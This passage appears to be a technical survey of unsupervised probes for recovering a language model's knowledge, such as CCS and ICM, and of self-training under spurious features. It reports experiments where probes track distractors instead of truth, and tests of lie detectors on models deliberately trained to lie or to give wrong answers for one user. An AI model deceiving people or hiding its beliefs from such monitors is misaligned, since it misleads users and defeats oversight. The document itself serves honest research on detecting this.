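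A feature can have high variance without forming two groups. Suppose the first entry of the activations had the same variance of 10 but followed a single broad Gaussian, as a text's length or formality might. A probe along it would have an average loss of 0.232, which is worse than the 0.081 for two groups centered on ±3 but much better than the 0.405 for the target when m = 1. Cutting a smooth range in half would therefore score better than finding a real category whose groups overlap. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that if a classifier ignores the useful feature entirely, giving more weight to a Gaussian feature unrelated to the class always lowers the loss.

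A confidence objective depends more on chance than principal component analysis does, because it can have several stable solutions. Principal component analysis has one best direction, apart from its sign. Schouten and Bloem found that the starting weights affected the accuracy of CCS most in datasets where several directions showed similar contrast between the members of a pair. The example with m = 2.5 behaves in the same way. In image classification, Shamsi and colleagues also found that runs with nearly identical entropy could differ widely in accuracy.

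The split of 56% to 44% would not hold in a real network. A random starting direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to both s and t, so the probe begins with very little weight on either. The weight on s grows faster during the long early phase, so fewer runs end at t.

Keeping the lowest-loss probe out of ten, as Burns and colleagues did, makes the result more repeatable, but in the example it makes the right answer less likely. Any run that reaches s has a lower loss than one that reaches t, so the procedure chooses t only if all ten runs end there. Even if 44% of single runs ended at t, the chance of that would be about 0.03%.

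### How many features resemble truth?

This problem would matter little if truth were nearly the only feature that fits. In the original proposal, Burns and colleagues argued that if a statement is true, its negation is false, and that few other features in a network share this logical structure. Burns later accepted that a search might also find something like "what a person would say", but expected the list of such features to be short. Tracking what a particular celebrity would think of every statement is of little use to a language model unless the prompt mentions them.

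If the list of consistent features is short, one can search for them one at a time, requiring each to be unrelated to those already found, and then work out which one represents the model's own view. Burns guessed that between two and eight candidates would remain, and thought that even a thousand would be manageable. One way to choose among them is to test them on questions that no human can answer. A feature that tracks human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while one that tracks what the model knows should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

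Farquhar and colleagues think the list of truth-like features is longer. Language models can represent many features, and representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps them predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs satisfies the same logic as truth, since someone who believes a statement generally disbelieves its negation. The researchers expect that adding more consistency requirements won't solve the problem, because a coherent person's beliefs will satisfy those too. The test with unanswerable questions would rule out people who know less than the model, but not the model's representation of another well-informed agent, a case that Burns considered harder but still solvable.

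The theorems do not settle this dispute, because they count labelings, almost all of which are meaningless, while Burns's claim is about the much smaller number of properties that a network represents clearly. Nobody has fully counted those properties for any large model. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant thought that features such as "true according to Alice" might be few enough to handle, but that arbitrary logical combinations of other features would not be. The search would then depend on those combinations being less salient.

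Some evidence suggests that making a list is feasible in small cases. Schouten and Bloem took statements that a city is, or is not, in a certain country, and looked for several contrasting directions at once. They found three in Llama-2-7B. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether they would be true without any "not", and the third separated statements containing "not" from those without it. The researchers could identify the directions because they knew the correct answers.

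Without those answers, a few labels might be less helpful than they were for the film reviews, where ten labels were almost certain to rule out the capitals probe because it is unrelated to sentiment. A feature that follows the beliefs of a well-informed person might agree with the truth on 95% of questions. It would match all ten labels 60% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% would take 59 labels. The labels would also have to be right on the questions where that person is wrong, which are the hardest for people to label.

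Canavan and colleagues tried a version of the listing idea in 2026. They reasoned that even if the most salient concept is the wrong one, several label-free predictors might include one that tracks the right concept. Combining such predictors sometimes improved the results, but not reliably.

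## What do probes find when another feature competes with truth?

The theorems don't determine which feature a probe will learn in practice, but researchers can test this by adding a distractor to the data. Because they know both the right answer and the distractor's value for every question, they can see which one the probe's output matches. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues ran several such tests on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of T5 with 11 billion each.

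For each test, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and reported all 50 results. They compared CCS with principal component analysis and with k-means, a standard method that groups points around a chosen number of centers. They applied both methods to the differences between the two members of each contrast pair.

### A random word after the answer

The ordinary prompt contained a film review and ended by giving its sentiment as "positive" or "negative". With this prompt, CCS, principal component analysis and k-means all classified sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, regardless of the review. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means now sorted the reviews mostly by the added word, and many of the CCS probes identified the added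 word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

This is odd at first because both members of a pair end in the same added word, so taking the difference should cancel it, just as it canceled the capitals in the film-review example. One possible explanation, which Farquhar and colleagues did not test, is that the answer word affects the activations more strongly before one added word than before the other. Suppose that along some direction the gap between the "positive" text and the "negative" text is 12 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and 6 when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the averages removes the average gap of 9, which leaves +3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed". If truth contributes only +2 or −2, the added word is the most prominent difference.

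The outcome also depended on the data and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text, the right choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means therefore found the right choice, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the word. The added words had less effect on probes of the T5 version fine-tuned to follow instructions, although some CCS probes still found the words instead of the right choice.

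### A character's opinion

Real datasets rarely contain stray words like "banana", so the next test used a more plausible distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, the researchers added Alice's judgment of whether it was positive or negative, which they had chosen at random. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and one of the two answers.

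The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes did not divide into two groups. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 required several.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, which is a much simpler feature than a representation of Alice's beliefs. Both explanations predict the same results. A probe that detects matching words is just as useless for classifying reviews, but it gives less support to the researchers' larger worry about features that represent other people's beliefs.

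Another test, also using DBpedia, left the opinion unstated. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a text. In the ordinary version, Alice always chose correctly. In the modified version, she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the right one was "company". The final example gave a new text and one of the two possible choices, without indicating what Alice would choose.

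Half of the new texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, although they did well on the other topics. The rest gave the correct answer. The probes differed only in their starting weights, so whether a user got the correct answer or Alice's was a matter of chance. Principal component analysis and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text.

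This result is harder to interpret than the one with random words because the prompt's last line was a statement about which choice Alice makes, not about the topic of the text. If Alice avoids the word "company", a statement that gives the wrong topic as her choice is true. A probe that followed Alice may therefore have tracked the truth of the sentence as written, even though the probe gave the wrong topic.

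### Prompt wording and the word "not"

Farquhar and colleagues also looked for problems without adding a distractor. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with a correct or an incorrect answer. In one prompt, they asked only whether the answer was true. In another, they first gave instructions to take the question literally and avoid common myths. In a third, they attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

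On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy and the two longer ones gave better results, especially with principal component analysis and k-means. The researchers argue that such instructions should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. But a warning about myths might change how the network processes the question and make truth more salient. A user without labels still would not have known which prompt to choose. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, and the ordinary T5 performed close to chance with nearly every prompt.

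Because CCS and principal component analysis often agreed despite their different rationales, Farquhar and colleagues thought that future methods might fail in similar ways.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that a feature of ordinary grammar can compete with truth. They paired simple statements with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained CCS probes on activations from LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. The table shows the results for three late layers.

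| Layer | CCS loss | Average probability without negation | Average probability with negation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |

The probes' losses were close to zero, but their accuracy was close to chance. In layers 56 and 60, the probes learned to detect negation, giving nearly every plain statement a high probability and nearly every negated one a low probability. In layer 52, they found something else unrelated to truth.

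Subtracting the averages failed to prevent the probes from relying on the negation, probably because the probes were not linear. They were small neural networks with a layer of 100 units, which can recognize a group by its shape even when both groups have the same average. A linear probe could hardly have produced averages of 0.990 and 0.012 on centered data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the loss allows the wrong answer than that the usual linear probe would find it.

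Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of logical consistency can single out truth. For any property P of a statement,

Pr(true and P) + Pr(false or not P) = 1

so a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" could satisfy the laws of probability as well as one that detects "true". The equation is correct, but it fits CCS imperfectly, because a probe applies the same test to both members of a pair. If a statement is true and most people reject it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. The probe would give both a probability near 0, which the consistency loss penalizes. "Most people believe this" is a more serious rival, since people who accept a statement generally reject its negation.

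Labels did not solve the problem of negation either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes on labeled statements about subjects such as animals and cities. These probes classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy but scored only 37% to 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

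### Tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues ran a broader set of tests in 2026, using versions of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text. Besides CCS and principal component analysis, they tested methods that prompt the model for an answer. In one, bootstrapped prompting, the model labels a set of examples, then labels the set again with its earlier labels included in the prompt as worked examples. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to the harder tasks.

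The first task used grade-school math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The question was whether the first solution was more correct than the second. One of the two solutions, chosen at random, was marked with an irrelevant feature.

| Added feature | What marked the chosen solution | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A professor had given the same final answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
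| Punctuation | Extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. This is plausible because confidence objectives tend to follow whatever separates the activations most widely. But the main evidence for each feature's salience is the drop in accuracy itself, so the experiment does not test the explanation independently. Unlike the other two features, the endorsement is also relevant to the question. The professor was right only half the time in this experiment, but in ordinary text a professor's answer to a school math problem is usually right, so using it would help a model predict text.

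The researchers' next dataset, LIAR, already contained a feature that could compete with truth. It consists of political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components.

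This is the most realistic failure among these experiments. The user asks about facts, but the probe confidently classifies claims by their politics, and nothing in the prompt suggests a problem. Part of the reason may be that the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, often lacks the knowledge needed to determine whether a politician's claim is correct, while the wording alone can reveal the claim's political leaning. A probe can't find knowledge that the network lacks, but a confidence objective will still favor a probe that confidently separates the claims by some other feature.

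The pattern was similar for comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting, however, had followed political leaning on LIAR. The easy-to-hard probe failed on both datasets, so correct labels for an easy task did not ensure that it tracked the right property on a harder one.

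### Rare cases and questions without answers

In all of these tests, the two answers were about equally common. But someone looking for malicious programs will probably have a collection that is nearly all harmless. Canavan and colleagues reproduced this situation with sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini had written most of them while trying either to complete an assigned task or to download and run dummy malware. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and a good detector had to rank malicious sequences above safe ones in a separate test set.

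With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger Llama model (70 billion parameters) reached an AUROC above 0.75, scoring 0.87. It had an advantage because it learned only from labeled number comparisons, not from the unbalanced data. On the smaller model, the same probe scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

Even the better scores may overstate how well the methods work. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could separate some of the sequences by detecting which model wrote the commands.

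Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the math solutions, principal component analysis, like CCS, did surprisingly well after training only on incorrect ones. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are than correct ones vary in how obviously right they are. Subtracting the averages would then leave more variation along the truth direction. Canavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

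They also mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. No answer to these is factually right, so a good method should give them scores near the middle and spread the scores for math solutions widely. If G is the set of math scores and P the set of political scores, the researchers' measure of relative confidence is

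½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

Suppose the two sets have the same average. If the standard deviation is 3 for math and 1 for politics, relative confidence is 4.5/5 = 90%. If the standard deviations are equal, it is 50%.

Every method that didn't use labels for the task scored below 60%, although some ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. If the math and political scores have the same average, a score of 60% means that the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the math scores. CCS failed differently, by largely separating the math solutions from the political claims. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and that the large difference between the two kinds of item made such a split more likely.

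These results are also a problem for Burns's proposed test, which uses questions that no human can answer and relies on probabilities near 50%. The test can't work if training for confidence pushes a probe's outputs toward 0 or 1 on such questions.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the algorithm behind the results of Wen and colleagues on bloggers and poems, searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. It scores a complete set of labels by

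U = α × [sum of log P(label | its example, all the other labeled examples)] − [number of contradictions]

The model computes each probability from the other labeled examples in its prompt. The sum is high if the model can confidently infer every label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. Labeling two different answers to the same problem as correct, for example, is a contradiction. The number α determines how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, and the researchers usually started it at 50.

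There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers likeliest, given the labels so far.
3. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to remove them.
4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount D, it keeps the change with probability e^(−D/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually decreases.

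Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. At a temperature of 10, it keeps a change that lowers U by 5 about 61% of the time, compared with 0.7% at a temperature of 1. The algorithm can also go back and correct labels it assigned earlier. On TruthfulQA, starting with eight wrong labels lowered final accuracy only moderately.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels. The table compares the result with CCS and with fine-tuning on each dataset's own labels. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

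| Task | CCS | ICM | Provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

On the first two tasks, ICM nearly matched training on correct labels. On Alpaca, it did better than training on the provided labels, each of which came from a single human annotator. The comparison with CCS is not quite equal, because CCS trains only a linear probe, while ICM ends by fine-tuning the model itself. However, the researchers used labels to choose the best layer and the better direction for CCS, which favored CCS in the reported results.

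The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

ICM has some of the same weaknesses as the confidence objectives. Without the penalty for contradictions, its search on Alpaca nearly always ended up giving every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. ICM also works only when the labels follow a concept that the model already uses for the task, so it did no better than guessing on the poems about the sun, even with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rule might well have scored highly once enough labels followed it, but the search started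 from eight random labels and had nothing to guide it to the rule.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It treats the pretrained model as a prior over possible behaviors and shows that methods of this kind succeed when the prior approximates the process that generated the data well. That condition holds reasonably well for arithmetic, which people have written a lot about, but fails for one person's arbitrary taste in poems.

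The errors in ICM's labels also followed a pattern. Wen and colleagues compared these labels with equally accurate ones that had random errors, and the ICM labels worked much better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that the ICM labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. This helps as long as that understanding is close to what the user wants. Otherwise, the mistakes will also be consistent, and harder to notice than random ones.

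Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. The failure of bootstrapped prompting on LIAR suggests that ICM might also label political statements by their leaning.

### When label-free probes do recover truth

CCS can work very well on simple facts. Schouten and Bloem tested it on activations from the answer word in Llama-2-7B. Its average accuracy was 99% to 100% on comparisons, Spanish–English translations and the locations of cities, but 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one text follows from another. The high scores come from short statements with few other properties that could compete with truth.

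Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a harmful statement and a safe one, for example that women are too emotional to lead and that women are effective leaders. In some pairs, one statement was the negation of the other. The researchers added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and trained a CCS probe on every layer.

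They were interested less in accuracy than in whether a probe contradicts itself. If it gives the safe statement a probability a and the harmful one a probability b, the chance that it accepts both or rejects both is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a probe gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14, the chance that both get the same answer is 0.20, treating the answers as independent. For probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88, it is 0.77. The full measure, the contradiction index, uses the separate outputs for "Yes" and "No". A control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed the index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between negated and reworded pairs in the larger models was only 0.07. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of "not" and not merely to an extra word.

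This is a useful check against the kind of failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but it does not show that the probes had found truth. Replacing "not" with "ttt" also removes the difference in pleasantness and social acceptability between the two statements, so a probe that tracked either of these would respond in the same way. Accuracy was also modest. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of the layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% in smaller models.

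*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that probes can recover truth when a model's output is false. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer truthfully for "Alice" but not for "Bob". For example, models trained on the addition dataset learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. EleutherAI also used models of this kind in its follow-up to CCS.

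They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with "Bob" in the prompt. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The lower value is the average AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the upper value is that of a probe trained on the right answers to Alice's hard questions. They also trained the label-free probes on all the questions at once, with both names, which is how CCS was meant to be trained.

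| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, on contrast pairs | Easy questions, Alice | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Easy questions, Alice | 54% | 0.71 |
| First principal component | Easy questions, Alice | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |
| First principal component | All questions | 36% | 0.65 |

The label-free probes recovered more than half of the gap on questions that the model answered wrongly and were harder than any in their training data. They rarely learned to reproduce Bob's errors. If a CCS probe did well on Alice's easy questions, it usually did well on Bob's hard ones, while probes trained with labels were less predictable. A user could therefore test a CCS probe on questions with known answers and have some confidence in how it would behave on others.

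But the probes did much worse when they were trained on all the data, even though being able to use all of it was supposed to be the advantage of not needing labels. When every prompt names Alice, a probe can't split the data by name. Adding Bob's questions means it could split the data by name or by Bob's systematic errors. Restricting the training data to questions that people can check, in contexts where they trust the model, is itself a form of supervision. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS does not benefit directly from being unsupervised, and that its strength is that it tends to find features that don't depend on the context.

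Varied wording caused another large drop. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template and none of it when the researchers randomly mixed ten or more templates. It recovered 52% when they kept the varied texts but ended each one with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct. Mixing templates lowered the labeled probe on contrast pairs only from 87% to 83%.

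Bob's errors are also simple, and a keyword marks exactly when they will occur. *Did You Lie?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a harder test with 13 reasoning models trained to lie. The models' written reasoning gave evidence that they believed something different from what they stated. Two of the detectors were probes that read activations, but none was a CCS probe. Detection improved with more capable models when prompts told them to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

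## When does self-training on a new domain drop a misleading feature, and when does it strengthen it?

Starting from a classifier trained on labeled examples should help, but the labels can mislead if an irrelevant feature matches them. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on labeled film reviews from a website where nearly all the favorable ones are in capitals, then applies it to many unlabeled reviews from a second website, where capitalization and opinion are unrelated. Minimizing entropy on the unlabeled reviews could make the classifier rely either less or more on capitals.

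Chen and colleagues studied when self-training on a new domain drops a misleading feature and when it strengthens one. They call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the source domain but is independent of the label in the target domain. Their example is a dataset for predicting repeat offenses in which race correlates with reoffending only because of biased sampling.

### The setting and the theorem

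Each input has a signal part x₁ and a spurious part x₂. In the target domain, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, x₁ depends on the label, and x₂ is Gaussian noise centered on zero. A linear classifier computes the score

z = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

without any information about which entries are spurious. The loss L(w) is the average of exp(−|z|) over the target data, the stand-in for entropy used in the earlier two-feature example. Training begins with the source classifier's weights and repeats the step

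w ← (w − η∇L(w)) / ‖w − η∇L(w)‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is a small step size. Dividing by the length keeps the weight vector at length 1. Chen and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to self-training in which the classifier relabels the data after every step.

Nothing in the loss penalizes w₂ directly. The main theorem nevertheless guarantees that w₂ shrinks toward zero under four conditions:

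- The signal forms groups that some classifier can place well away from the boundary. Each group has a single peak and a density that changes smoothly.
- The signal part of the starting weights has a length of at least 0.5.
- The spurious part contributes little to the starting scores. With the constant the researchers suggest, the variance of its contribution can be at most 0.03.
- The starting loss on the target data is low.

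The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The theorem does not guarantee the final accuracy, since a classifier can ignore x₂ and still use x₁ badly. For a signal with one Gaussian group per class, the researchers proved the stronger result that a sufficiently accurate starting classifier converges to the best possible one.

### Why confident examples reduce the spurious weight

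Suppose for simplicity that the signal part of an example gives a score of 3 and the spurious part adds or subtracts 1 equally often. The loss is then e^(−4) = 0.018 or e^(−2) = 0.135, averaging 0.077, compared with e^(−3) = 0.050 without the spurious part. Losing a unit of confidence raises the loss by more than gaining a unit lowers it, so a smaller spurious weight reduces the average loss for this example.

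An example with a signal score of 0 has the opposite effect. Its loss is 1 without the spurious part and 0.368 with it, because a shift in either direction moves the score away from the boundary. The two losses are equal at a signal score of about 0.75.

The arithmetic is the same for a signal score of −3, so a confident mistake based on the signal also reduces the spurious weight. Accuracy matters indirectly. The spurious feature is unrelated to the label in the target domain, so a classifier can be accurate there only if the signal determines most of its answers.

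Chen and colleagues' first example of failure is the classifier mentioned earlier that ignores the useful feature, so all its signal scores are 0. They consider this unlikely in practice because such a classifier would do no better than guessing on the target data.

Their second failure example starts with a low loss. For example, suppose 95% of examples have correct signal scores of magnitude 10 and the other 5% have scores of 0. The table keeps these scores fixed and varies how much the spurious part adds or subtracts.

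| Spurious contribution | Loss from the confident 95% | Loss from the unsure 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0184 | 0.0185 |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 0.0068 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.00118 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |

The loss is almost flat for the confident examples, so the unsure minority determines the direction of training. The damage is limited in this case because the spurious contribution stops growing at about 3.9. That is too small to reverse a signal score of 10, so the confident examples keep their correct answers.

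The condition that groups be smooth and single-peaked rules out such data. A smooth group always contains moderately confident examples, and these have enough influence to reduce the spurious weight.

### Colored digits and celebrity photographs

Chen and colleagues also tested neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. They colored handwritten digits so that the color usually indicated the digit in the source domain but was random in the target domain. They also trained a network to classify gender in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, using a source set of 1,250 blond men and 1,749 non-blond women.

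| Task | Target accuracy before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, color matches in 95% of source images | 82% | 91% |
| Digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 94% | 96% |
| Gender in CelebA | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, color matches in 97% of source images | 72% | 67% |

Between the first and last rows, the share of matching colors rises by only two percentage points, but self-training goes from correcting the classifier to making it worse. The classifier in the last row was still 98% accurate on source images, so testing it on the source domain would not have revealed the problem. The increase in matching colors both increased reliance on color and lowered the starting accuracy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes.

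For the two-group digit task, the researchers recolored each test image 1,000 times to see how much the network's output depended on color. On 92.5% of the images, self-training changed the output as the theory predicts. The average score across recolorings kept its sign and moved further from zero, and color caused less variation around it. Self-training corrected 349 mistakes and introduced 86. Some of the new mistakes also fit the theory, because the network had already associated the digit's shape with the wrong group and the color had happened to produce the right answer.

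The CelebA experiment is further from the theorem's assumptions, because hair color and gender were still correlated in the 57,000 target photographs, as they are in the full collection, and the researchers kept training on the labeled source photographs. But the predictions that self-training corrected were mostly for blond women, men who were not blond, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles, as one would expect if the network had come to rely less on hair.

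*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of methods for detecting objects in images, argues that self-training amplifies a source classifier's bias because the only training signal is the classifier's own output. Chen and colleagues' results, however, show that this signal can sometimes correct the bias. The survey also warns that success on a simple shift may not carry over to real domains, which can differ in appearance, context and layout all at once. This warning applies more directly to Chen and colleagues' results because their color shifts were artificial.

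### How strong the signal has to be

The theorem covers only starting classifiers that use the spurious feature very little. If the feature predicts the source labels perfectly, ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that uses it heavily. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes self-training that starts from such a classifier.

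In their model, the signal is at +γ for one class and −γ for the other in both domains. There are also d spurious entries, which all equal the label in the source domain and are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in the target domain. Training on the source data gives the signal and spurious directions weights in the ratio γ to √d. With γ = 0.5 and d = 20, the signal's weight is 0.11, far below the 0.5 that Chen and colleagues require. The target accuracy is

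Φ(γ² / (σ√d))

where Φ is the standard Gaussian probability used earlier.

Garg and colleagues proved that self-training from this classifier ends with all the weight on the spurious direction and 50% accuracy if σ is at least 1 and γ is at most 1/(2√σ). If γ is at least σ, it ends with all the weight on the signal and 100% accuracy. The table uses σ = 1 and d = 20. Its middle row meets neither condition and comes from calculating the loss directly.

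| Signal γ | Loss using only the signal | Loss using only the spurious direction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.523 | 52% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.523 | 56% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.523 | 59% | 100% |

For γ = 0.8, using only the signal gives the lower loss, but self-training does not reach that solution. The loss peaks between the two directions, at a point where a classifier would be about 79% accurate. A classifier that starts above that accuracy would end at 100%, while one that starts below it ends at 50%. Results on the colored digits were similar, with accuracy improving from 82% and falling from 72%.

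Self-training doesn't always need a good start. When γ = 1, a starting accuracy of 59% is enough because the signal varies as much across the target data as the noise in any spurious direction. This variation makes the signal salient, and salience is also why a label-free probe finds capitals in the film reviews.

A better starting representation can help when the signal is weaker. Contrastive pretraining, which is unrelated to contrast pairs, trains a network without labels to give similar activations to altered copies of the same image. In Garg and colleagues' model, this strengthened the signal relative to the spurious feature, and self-training then removed the remaining reliance on that feature. Across eight benchmarks of real images, average target accuracy was 48.9% with source training alone, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both. Self-training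 in these experiments also used altered images and continued to train on the source labels, which gave it more protection against relying on spurious features than the version in the theorem had.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that self-training gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy when the data form two round groups of the same shape. The only condition on the starting classifier is that its error is below a fixed constant, and the number of labels needed to train such a classifier grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But for Gaussian groups and the exponential loss, the paper's formula puts the constant at no more than about 0.16%, or one mistake in 600. Constants in proofs are often stricter than necessary, so the method may tolerate much worse classifiers. The proof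 also doesn't cover data in which a spurious direction has more noise than the others, because the groups would not be round.

### Moving in small steps

If the domain changes gradually, developers can adapt the classifier to each intermediate stage before moving to the next. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) tested this by classifying photographs of American high school seniors by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but 75% accurate on ones from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training in chronological order on 14,000 unlabeled photographs from the years between raised it to 84%.

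Their theorem requires each point to move less than the margin the classifier enforces, the class proportions to stay the same, and some linear classifier to separate the classes well at every stage. If ρ is the largest movement in one step and R is the limit on the length of the weights, the loss after T steps is at most

[2/(1 − ρR)]^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error)

With ρR = 0.5, each step multiplies the bound by 4. Ignoring sampling error, a starting loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.64 after two steps. After three steps, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss itself grows exponentially. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) later proved a much tighter bound for the same method.

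Limiting the weights stops a classifier from simply inflating its scores. Removing the limit lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the photographs and from 88% to 46% on digits that gradually rotated.

Gradual self-training may be less useful against spurious features. It did not help when Kumar and colleagues created the intermediate stages by mixing in more and more images from the target domain. The proportions change slowly in such a mixture, but the new images are still far from the old ones. A spurious correlation can fade in the same way. For example, the share of favorable reviews written in ordinary type instead of capitals may rise slowly, even though no review is partway between the two.

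### When neighbors can correct a label

To analyze deep networks, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced the assumptions of linear models and Gaussian groups with a condition called expansion. A set of examples expands by a factor c if its neighborhood within the same class, which includes the set itself, has at least c times the set's probability. Two examples are neighbors if small changes or permitted alterations, such as cropping an image, can make them identical.

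Their method trains a new classifier to match the source classifier's labels while giving neighbors the same answer. Correctly labeled neighbors can then outweigh a wrong label. The theorem requires the source classifier to be wrong on less than a third of each class, and sets of up to the size of those mistakes to expand by a factor of more than 3. The new error is at most

[2/(c − 1)] × (old error) + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ

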